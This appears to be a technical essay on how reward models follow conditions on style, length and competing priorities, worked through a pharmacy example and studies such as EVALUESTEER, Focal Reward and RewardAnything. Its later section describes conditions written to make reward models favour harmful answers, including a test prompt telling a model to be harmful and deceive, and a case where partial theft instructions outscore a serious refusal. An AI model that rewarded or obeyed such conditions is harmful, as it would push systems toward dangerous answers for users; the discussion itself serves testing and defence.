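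Developers have good reasons to control style. A pharmacy might want short, plain replies because many of its customers are ill or in a hurry. But reward models learn to use style as a shortcut for judging quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such shortcuts by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, the asterisks that mark bold text, and words repeated from the query.

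Length is the hardest of these to deal with, because a longer reply often contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a judge's preferences into qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and the amount of information, which does. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that people want different lengths for different queries, and that earlier attempts to remove length bias made reward models less accurate by ignoring this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also detects overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias.

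A condition might avoid both errors by stating which length or tone suits the case. That works only if the reward model applies the stated style and still follows the rest of the condition.

### A test that crosses values with style

*EVALUESTEER* gives a judge two replies and a profile of a user's values and style preferences, and the judge predicts which reply that user would prefer. The values come from the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral and political attitudes, from which the researchers chose 18 real respondents with varied views. The style preferences cover verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, each with two settings, which gives 16 combinations. Pairing each respondent's values with each style combination makes 288 invented users.

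For each of 24 questions, such as "Should I believe in God?", GPT-4o wrote two replies that lean towards opposite answers to a survey item. It then rewrote them in strongly contrasting styles. The verbose versions average 218 words and the concise ones 49.

Each question yields six pairs for each style trait. In four of them the replies differ in values, and the one that fits the user's values counts as correct unless the judge has other instructions. In the other two, the replies take the same stance and differ only in style. The total is

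$$288 \text{ users} \times 24 \text{ questions} \times 4 \text{ traits} \times 6 \text{ pairs} = 165{,}888$$

The researchers tested six judges. Four were general language models told to choose a reply: GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The other two were Skywork classifiers trained on preference data. They are closer to the reward models developers use in reinforcement learning.

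### Default tastes

Even without a profile, the judges had clear preferences. Most chose verbose replies over concise ones, cold and formal replies over warm ones, and difficult prose over easy prose, though Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured concise replies. GPT-4.1 Mini also favoured confident wording. On the survey questions, the judges tended to choose secular answers, such as replies that gave God little importance.

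The pharmacy wants short, plain, friendly replies, the opposite of most of these defaults. If its reward model had the same preferences and no style condition, reinforcement learning would push the chat model towards long, stiff replies. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning has consistently made replies longer, and that both people and models tend to favour longer replies when comparing them.

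### One relevant line among 200

Without a profile, the best judge was 42% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing, so its default choices conflicted with users' preferences slightly more often than they matched them. With a full profile, its accuracy rose to about 75%. Adding only the values or only the style preferences raised accuracy by about 12 points on average across the judges, and adding both raised it further.

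GPT-4.1's accuracy as a judge was above 99% when it received only the relevant lines of a profile. A full profile contains about 200 value statements, and usually only a few matter for a given question. In the example about believing in God, the deciding line is "God is not important in my life". The judge has to find that line among statements about immigration, trust in the police and how often the user reads a newspaper before it can apply it.

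However, the 25-point gap overstates how much a long condition lowers scores. The researchers used GPT-4.1, which was not one of the six judges, to filter the data. They kept only the questions on which it chose perfectly when given the relevant lines, so its score had to be near 100%. To measure the effect of length alone, they would need to give the six judges the short profiles too. The high score does show that the replies contain the information needed to choose correctly.

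This still gives developers a reason to keep conditions short. A pharmacy with a 200-line policy could use a program to select the lines relevant to each query and give the reward model only those. The program could select the wrong lines, but its selections are easier to inspect than how the reward model uses all 200.

### When values and style point to different replies

In one of the six pairs, the reply that better fits the user's values is in the wrong style, and the other reply is in the right style. When the prompt gave neither priority, all six judges favoured style, by an average of 32.8 percentage points, or roughly 66% to 34%. The classifier based on Qwen 3 had the largest gap, 46.6 points, choosing style in about 73% of these conflicts.

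The judges may have favoured style because the profile had about 200 value statements and only four style statements, which made the relevant value much harder to find. The researchers therefore repeated the test with four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value, but the judges still favoured style.

Style may be easier to check than values. A judge can see at a glance whether a reply is concise, and a style preference applies to every query, whereas matching a reply to "God is not important in my life" takes some inference. A judge can also give up less by choosing style over values than by choosing values over style. The rewriting prompts asked for maximum contrast in style, but the reply that fits the user's values less well is sometimes only more neutral, as in the questions about abortion. Some users might accept a neutral reply in the style they like, so choosing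 style over values is not always clearly a mistake.

The same tendency could do harm if it applied to a company's rules. For example, a pharmacy's condition might tell the reward model to prefer replies that are warm and that decline dosage questions. A friendly reply that gave the dose could outscore a curt one that declined. *EVALUESTEER* tested attitudes rather than rules, so this is a guess.

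### Stating a priority and reasoning first

Two obvious remedies are to tell the judge which part of the profile takes priority and to have it reason in writing before it chooses. The table gives accuracy with a full profile for three of the judges on three of the style traits. Accuracy on the fourth trait, warmth, was usually 2 or 3 points lower.

| Judge | No priority (%) | Values first (%) | Style first (%) |
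|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66.4 | 67.3 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, with reasoning | 70.8 | 73.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 71.1 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 70.0 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3 | 59.6 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 55.4 | 54.5 | 53.6 |

Telling GPT-4.1 Mini to put values first raised its accuracy by just 0.9 points. Only one pair in six contains a conflict, so a small change was to be expected. If the whole gain came from those pairs, the share it settled in favour of values rose by about 5 points. A judge that went from settling a third of conflicts in favour of values to settling all of them that way would have gained 11 points overall. The instruction therefore seems to have had only a modest effect.

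Reasoning helped GPT-4.1 Mini most when the profile put values first, and slightly hurt it when style came first. This fits the idea that the model needs to reason about values but not about style. In one case, the model chose a faith-affirming reply for a secular user, but chose the right one when it had to write down the user's relevant values first.

Gemini gained nothing from reasoning, and Llama lost between 5 and 9 points. The researchers think that limiting output to 800 tokens and switching off Gemini's built-in reasoning may have hurt its results. For Llama, they suggest that a model has to recognise the relevant values before reasoning about them can help.

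### How far the results apply

The researchers derived the correct answers from survey responses and assigned styles, not from real users' choices between the replies. They assumed that a user always prefers the reply closer to their stated views. Three annotators from the research team checked whether 200 replies expressed the intended value and style, and 98.6% of their ratings were acceptable. They did not check whether anyone would prefer those replies. Every user is paired with the same 24 questions, so the 165,888 pairs are much less varied than one might expect from a dataset of that size.

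The judges also date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers tested them without further training on profiles like these. Pitis and colleagues' preference-reversal experiments suggest that such training could help a lot, though the conditions in those experiments were much shorter than these profiles.

### Training on length limits

Length is a convenient place to try this, because a program can count words and create the labels. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, used this to train reward models on explicit length limits. (They are a different team from the Cai and colleagues behind InternLM2.)

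They first showed how heavily ordinary reward models can rely on length. They trained six on a public set of conversations, then replaced the query in each test pair with an unrelated one. Accuracy barely changed. One model scored 63.9% with the right queries and 64.4% with the wrong ones, and all six still preferred the same response in at least 85% of pairs. In the original test data, the preferred response was the longer one in 59.8% of pairs. Always picking the longer response would therefore have scored within about 4 points of all six models and beaten three of them.

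Response-conditioned Bradley-Terry training adds pairs that compare two versions of the query for one response, instead of two responses to one query. One version is the original, and the other also contains a length limit. Suppose labellers preferred reply B, which has 40 words, to reply A, which has 15. The new pairs could be:

| Response | Should score higher with | Should score lower with |
|---|---|---|
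| Reply B (40 words, preferred) | the question alone | the question and "Answer in 20 words or less" |
| Reply A (15 words, rejected) | the question and "Answer in 20 words or less" | the question alone |

If z⁻ is a limit that the response breaks and z⁺ is one that it meets, the loss on the new pairs is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,z^-,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(x,z^+,y_l) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

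where r(x, y) is the score without a limit. The response is the same on both sides of each comparison, so a general taste for long responses can't predict the label. The reward model has to compare the response's length with the limit. Cai, Zhu and colleagues point out in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, that nobody needs another language model to create these pairs.

Training needs both rows of the table. When the researchers used only one kind of new pair, accuracy at following length limits was between 33% and 46%, worse than guessing. With only the first row, the reward model learned that any length limit should lower the score, even one the response met. With only the second, it learned the opposite. Again, the model reacted to the presence of a condition without applying its content.

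### Less length bias without a limit

Cai, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the training also improved ordinary judgements by having GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better response shorter and once with it longer. A rule based on length alone would therefore score 50%. The queries contained no length limits. ODIN is an earlier method that tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model.

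| Base model | Ordinary training (%) | ODIN (%) | Response-conditioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B Instruct | 60.8 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 59.3 | 67.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.6 | 60.9 | 72.4 |

The six base models scored between 10 and 17 points higher than with ordinary training. The new pairs roughly double the training data, but the extra data can't fully explain the gains, because adding only one kind of new pair gave almost no improvement. Learning when length matters seems to have helped the models ignore it in other cases.

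The benefit carried over to reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained a small Qwen2 policy with PPO, its replies were less than half as long with response-conditioned reward models as with ordinary ones. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was also higher, at 44.1% versus 38.3% with the smaller reward model and 49.3% versus 40.3% with the larger. These win rates are against the policy before PPO, so even the best trained policy did not win most of its comparisons, though ties may account for some of the shortfall.

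The gains were larger with direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct won 42.5% of comparisons after ordinary training and 64.3% after the response-conditioned version, with replies 17% shorter. A variant of the method from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, which also trains on length limits, gave the shortest replies in all four experiments but lowered the win rate in three.

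The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. None of the new pairs compares two different responses under the same limit, so the training data don't show whether an excellent 25-word reply should beat a mediocre 18-word reply when the limit is 20 words.

### Other traits, and leaving style out of the condition

Cai, Zhu and colleagues treat length as a test case and expect the method to extend to other superficial features. Format looks like the easiest next step, since a program can count bold markers or bullet points as reliably as words and could create the same kind of pairs for an instruction like "use no bold text". Warmth is harder because a person or another model would have to label it, and the labels could reflect that judge's tastes.

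A developer can also handle style outside the reward model, as Sun and colleagues did with SALMON's length bonus. A formula is exact and doesn't depend on the reward model interpreting an instruction correctly. But SALMON's formula distinguished only between general and reasoning questions, so it gave extra words the same bonus in a reply about a painkiller dose as in a short story.

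## Which conflicts does conditioning leave unresolved?

A pharmacy might give its reward model the condition "Prefer replies that are helpful and safe." This works for most queries, because the most helpful reply is also safe. It changes little for the painkiller question, where reply B is more helpful and reply A is safer. The condition doesn't rank helpfulness against safety, so how the reward model ranks the two replies depends on what it learned in training.

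### Which instruction comes first

In SALMON's training data, the principle with the largest score gap between the two responses settles such conflicts and sets the label. The appendix example described earlier uses the negated Ethical principle, so the less ethical response wins. With the ordinary Ethical principle, the more ethical response would win, because the gap on ethics is 2 points and the gaps on the other principles are 1. But if the less ethical response had scored 8 instead of 6 for being specific, its 3-point lead there would have outweighed ethics, and the reward model would have learned to prefer it.

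In the real data, the gaps come from log-probabilities, so they reflect the labelling model's confidence, not how much the difference matters. A difference in conciseness, which is easy to judge, could therefore produce a larger gap than a missing warning about mixing two medicines, which is easy to overlook. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that balancing conflicting principles can "yield unexpected results", and they want ethicists and others with a stake to help refine the principles. Better principles would help, but the labelling rule would still settle each conflict by the size of the gap.

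The simplest remedy is to state the order of priority in the system prompt. In *RewardAnything*'s tests of correctness and length, the largest gains came from principles with explicit rules for combining their aims, such as a rule that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one. A pharmacy could write: "A reply that recommends a dangerous dose always ranks below one that does not. Among the rest, prefer the more useful."

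The benchmark in those tests always counts the correct response as better, so the gains show that stating a priority order helps when the benchmark uses the same order. A reward model may also fail to apply the order it is given. In the style tests, telling GPT-4.1 Mini to put values first raised its accuracy by only 0.9 points.

### Hard rules and weighted criteria

A developer can instead judge each criterion separately and let a formula enforce the order. Suppose usefulness scores lie between −5 and 5, as InternLM2's scores do, and let b(y) be 1 if a reply breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

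$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{useful}}(x,y) - M\,b(y)$$

If breaking the rule subtracts M points and M is 10, a reply that breaks it always loses to one that keeps it. With M at 3, the rule-breaking reply wins whenever it is more than 3 points more useful. A weighted sum with modest weights therefore lets a reply break a rule and still win if it is useful enough.

In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining criteria. A judge model scored responses from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the researchers used the combined scores to train three Qwen chat models. One baseline, Veto, uses hard rules as a gate. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of chat, writing, emotional intelligence, science and health.

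| How the criteria combine | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Hard rules as a gate (Veto) | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Emphasis on the lowest-scoring criterion | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Fixed weights (better of two versions) | 43.5 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward (better of two versions) | 45.7 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The gate scored 3 to 5 points lower than fixed weights. On AlpacaEval, training with the gate lowered the largest model's score from 63.4 to 57.5. One possible reason is that when all eight sampled responses to a query break a rule and receive the same low reward, the rewards provide no basis for favoring any of them. Llama 2's threshold rule avoids this by rewarding blocked responses according to their safety scores.

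These benchmarks measure general quality, but a developer adds a gate to prevent particular failures. A model that scores 3 points lower on average could still be the better choice for a pharmacy if it never recommended a dangerous dose.

Focal Reward, which itself has no gate, gives more weight to criteria that the policy has not yet learned to meet. It borrows this idea from focal loss, which InternLM2 also adapted. For each query, it estimates how well the sampled responses already satisfy each criterion, as a number P between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)² and rescales the weights so that their total stays the same.

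In one example, a user asked for role play in the first person. Fixed weights ranked a fluent, detailed response highly even though it wasn't in the first person, while Focal Reward favoured one that followed the instruction. On general chat data, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on hard criteria was 47.4% with Focal Reward and 39.2% with fixed weights, while its pass rate on easy criteria was about the same with both.

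The same mechanism could weaken a safety rule that the policy usually obeys. Suppose seven of eight replies score 10 for safety and one scores 0, while the average for usefulness is 5. With a plain average, P is 0.875 for safety and 0.5 for usefulness, so their weights are multiplied by 0.016 and 0.25 respectively. If the two criteria started with equal weights, usefulness would then count 16 times as much as safety. The unsafe reply, though 10 points behind on safety, could overtake a safe one with a lead of only 0.63 points on usefulness. Focal Reward's own average gives more weight to high-reward responses, which would probably reduce the weight on safety further. Developers who use this method should keep safety rules out of the reweighting.

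Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, separate rules that a program can check from those that need judgement. Before training, GPT-5 writes a list of weighted criteria for each query. Another language model extracts explicit constraints, such as word limits and forbidden phrases, and turns them into small programs. Each response then receives three scores between 0 and 1: s_r for the written criteria, s_g for overall quality and s_c for the share of programs it passes. The reward is

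$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha\, s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where α sets the weight of overall quality. For queries without explicit constraints, the formula leaves out s_c.

A program checks each constraint exactly, but a reply that breaks one can still score higher than a reply that doesn't. Suppose the pharmacy's only constraint is a limit of 40 words, and α is 1. A 90-word reply that is perfect in every other way scores (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. A mediocre reply within the limit, with 0.4 for the criteria and 0.5 for overall quality, scores only 0.63. Weng and colleagues reduce α during reinforcement learning, so constraints gradually count for more. If α reached 0, the shorter reply would score 0.70 and the longer one 0.50.

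All four chat models that Weng and colleagues trained with this reward improved on IFEval, by 2.1 to 12.1 points, whereas InternLM2's chat models got worse on IFEval during reinforcement learning. Some improvement was likely, because both the reward and IFEval use programs to check explicit instructions, and 5,000 of the 13,000 training queries came from an instruction-following dataset. The four models also improved on Arena Hard and two writing benchmarks, which suggests that rewarding them for following constraints did not make their replies worse in general.

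Weng and colleagues write programs only for surface features and leave questions of meaning to the judge model. A pharmacy could use these programs to check a word limit, but it would still rely on a model to recognise dangerous advice.

### Is a point of safety worth a point of usefulness?

Any formula that adds, averages or compares scores from different conditions assumes that the scores share a scale. Ordinary preference training gives no such guarantee, because both responses in a training pair have the same condition. If we add a constant c_z to every score under condition z, the difference between the two scores stays the same:

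$$\big(r(x,z,y_w)+c_z\big) - \big(r(x,z,y_l)+c_z\big) = r(x,z,y_w) - r(x,z,y_l)$$

The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so it cannot distinguish a reward model whose safety scores run from −1 to 1 from one whose scores run from 2 to 4.

The ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, but InternLM2's barrier penalty also depends on their mean. For any given difference, the penalty is lowest when the mean is zero. The pull towards zero is weak, with a slope of about 0.002 at a score of 1, but the ranking loss does not counteract it, so scores under every condition should centre roughly on zero.

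Zero then corresponds to a typical response in that condition's training pairs. If the safety pairs mostly compare dangerous replies with slightly less dangerous ones, while the poetry pairs compare good poems with better ones, a score of 0 means a dangerous reply under the safety condition and a good poem under the poetry condition.

The scale of the scores can also differ between objectives. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently labellers chose one response over the other. If safety labellers follow their guidelines 90% of the time, a typical gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If usefulness labellers follow theirs 70% of the time, it is 0.85. In a sum of the two scores, safety would count 2.6 times as much, only because its guidelines were easier to apply. InternLM2's focal loss changes the size of these gaps but does not put safety and usefulness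 on the same scale.

This matters least when each query always gets the same condition. A constant offset then raises the score of every reply to that query equally, and the critic learns to predict it. The offset doesn't change how the reward model ranks the replies, but a condition with larger score gaps between replies will move the policy further from the reference model under the same KL penalty.

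If one query receives different conditions at random, a constant still does not change which reply earns the most on average, because every reply benefits from it equally often. But it adds noise. When a share q of the scores comes from a condition that scores everything c points higher, the extra variance is

$$q(1-q)\,c^2$$

With q at 0.6 and c at 3, the standard deviation of this noise is about 1.5 points, more than the 1-point gap between replies A and B in the first example. The critic cannot remove the noise because it does not receive the condition. Differences in the size of a point are more harmful because they change the trade-off between objectives, as in the misrouting example.

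The constant causes the most harm when a developer compares scores across conditions directly. Suppose the developer builds a fine-tuning set from every response that scores above 1. If poetry scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of poems qualify. If safety scores have the same spread but average 0.8, about 42% of safety replies qualify, even if they are no better as safety replies than the poems are as poems. Keeping the top 16% under each condition fixes this easily, but the developer still has to decide how many safety replies the set should contain.

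Putting all scores in the same range does not settle how much each constraint counts. Weng and colleagues convert their three scores to a range of 0 to 1 so that overall quality does not dominate. But when α is 1 and a query has one constraint, breaking it lowers the reward by a third of the maximum. With ten constraints, breaking one lowers it by a thirtieth, the same as losing one point out of ten for overall quality. Adding nine trivial formatting rules would thus make the original rule count for a tenth as much.

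Verbal descriptions of each score don't fully solve the problem either. The prompt in *RewardAnything* defines every score from 1 (poor adherence) to 5 (perfect adherence). But it also includes an instruction to use the full range when responses vary substantially, so a response's score can depend on which other responses are in the list.

It is more reliable to define a score of zero by something people can label. The cost model in *Safe RLHF*, for example, sets zero as the boundary between safe and harmful responses. Even then, the developer has to choose how much usefulness to give up for a point of safety.

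### Choosing a condition for an ambiguous query

Giving each query a single condition avoids most problems of scale, but someone then has to choose the condition, and for the painkiller question that choice largely decides the answer. Sun and colleagues warn that a policy will meet unpredictable situations during reinforcement learning. They call for research on selecting principles for each task and present their own method as a starting point.

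One way to automate the choice is to let the reward model make it. *RewardAnything* describes a 2025 method by Liu, Wang and colleagues in which the reward model writes several principles for a query and picks the best one. *RewardAnything* objects that people can reasonably rank the same responses differently. For the painkiller question, for example, no single principle is best for both a parent checking a packet and someone thinking about an overdose.

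Weng and colleagues use a 4-billion-parameter model to give each query a broad task label, or "general" when the user's intent is unclear. The label guides GPT-5 as it writes the criteria. The general label avoids forcing an ambiguous query into the wrong category, but GPT-5 still has to set the weight of a warning about overdoses.

The advantage is that GPT-5 makes this decision in writing before the policy produces any responses, and the same criteria apply to every response. A pharmacy could look up the criteria for every query that mentions medicines and correct their weights. It could also have a person review every query labelled "general", since the classifier has marked its intent as unclear. The benchmark results cover the whole method, so they do not show how often the labels and weights were right.

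Any method of selection also needs a goal. Choosing the most likely condition keeps the number of mistakes low, but some mistakes are much worse than others. Let p be the probability that the person asking is in danger, H the harm of applying the usefulness condition to someone in danger, and U the cost of applying the safety condition to someone who simply needs an answer. The safety condition is the better choice when

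$$pH > (1-p)\,U, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{U}{U+H}$$

If H is 50 times U, the threshold is about 2%. If 3% of the people asking are in danger, a router that always chooses usefulness is right 97% of the time, but always choosing safety would do less harm. If H is only 10 times U, the threshold rises to 9%, and always choosing usefulness does less harm. Preference labels do not supply the ratio of H to U, and two sensible pharmacists could disagree about it.

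Often the developer can avoid the choice by writing a condition that serves both kinds of user: "Prefer replies that give the maximum dose on the packet, warn against exceeding it and say where to get urgent help." Reply B would score well under this condition with one extra sentence. But some queries have no reply that suits everyone. A question about how many tablets would be fatal could come from a worried parent or from someone at risk. The condition could favour replies that ask what has happened and give an emergency number, though this would delay an answer to the parent.

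### Conditions that ask for harm

The better a reward model follows its condition, the more damage a bad condition can do. In the reversal tests described earlier, Llama 3 Instruct reversed about 77% of its rankings when conditioned to prefer bad answers. This is good for steerability but worrying if strangers can write the condition.

SALMON trained its reward model on conditions of this kind. Sun and colleagues wrote a negated Ethical principle under which the AI should avoid content that is "free from offensive, discriminatory, or harmful material", so the reward model learned to reward harmful content when the condition calls for it.

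When the developer writes every condition, as in InternLM2's design, the main danger is that they write one carelessly. The danger grows if customers can supply their own conditions. Screening those conditions would help, but a harmful one can look innocent. For example, "Prefer replies that answer every question in full" is fine for recipes, but it also rewards detailed instructions when someone asks how to make a bomb.

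The prompt in *RewardAnything* instructs the model to place the principle above general preferences but not to endorse harmful content, whatever the principle. The paper's example shows how loosely a model can apply such an instruction. In it, the principle is to tease gently, and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation.

| Response | Score (1 to 5) | Place in ranking |
|---|---|---|
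| Jokes about a plan, then discourages stealing | 5 | 1st |
| Refuses playfully and suggests legal alternatives | 4 | 2nd |
| Refuses seriously and suggests legal alternatives | 1 | 3rd |
| Jokes, then begins listing tools and steps | 2 | 4th |

The ranking puts the instructions for theft last, but the scores put them above the serious refusal. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, here 3. If a developer trained a policy on these scores, GRPO would discourage the serious refusal twice as strongly as the instructions for theft. Part of RewardAnything's training reward depended on its scores and rankings agreeing, so the mismatch is an error by the standard it was trained on. The example illustrates the output format, and one case can't show how often such errors happen.

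On the broader RM-Bench benchmark, RewardAnything still ranked 90.2% of the safety pairs correctly when given a principle about factual accuracy. The model it was built from scored 84.4%, and a conventional reward model from Skywork scored 96.0%. RewardAnything therefore keeps most of its safety preferences when the principle concerns something else. Its developers leave to future work the problem of principles written to manipulate it.

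*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a harsher test in which a chat model's system prompt contains four principles: be harmful, comply with harmful requests, deceive people and give dangerous information. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges whether the responses substantially fulfil the harmful requests.

A developer could adapt this test for a reward model by pairing a refusal with a harmful answer to each of several hundred dangerous queries. The developer would then compare how often the refusal outscores the harmful answer under the four harmful principles and with no condition. If 300 randomly chosen pairs produced no failures, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar pairs was below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The reward model would also need to pass a steerability test with harmless conditions, since a model that ignored every condition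 could pass the first test.

The trained chat model needs testing too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that rewarding a chat model for harmful answers to one kind of prompt taught it to give harmful answers mainly to that kind of prompt. A safety test could therefore miss most of the harmful answers if it leaves out the queries on which a bad condition applied.

A stronger floor keeps the safety check separate from the customer's condition. The developer can adapt Llama 2's threshold rule, so that the customer's condition z counts only if a response reaches a threshold t under a fixed safety condition, z_safe:

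$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,z_{\text{safe}},y) - 10 & \text{if } r(x,z_{\text{safe}},y) < t \\ r(x,z,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The safety score's input excludes the customer's text, so that text cannot lower the standard. On InternLM2's scale, subtracting 10 puts every blocked response below every permitted one, even if scores under the two conditions are not comparable. The blocked responses still have different scores, so the policy can learn which are less dangerous.

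The floor is only as reliable as the reward model's judgement under the safety condition. The instructions for theft will pass if the threshold is too low, but a threshold that is too high will block legitimate uses, such as a crime novelist's condition that favours convincing threats.
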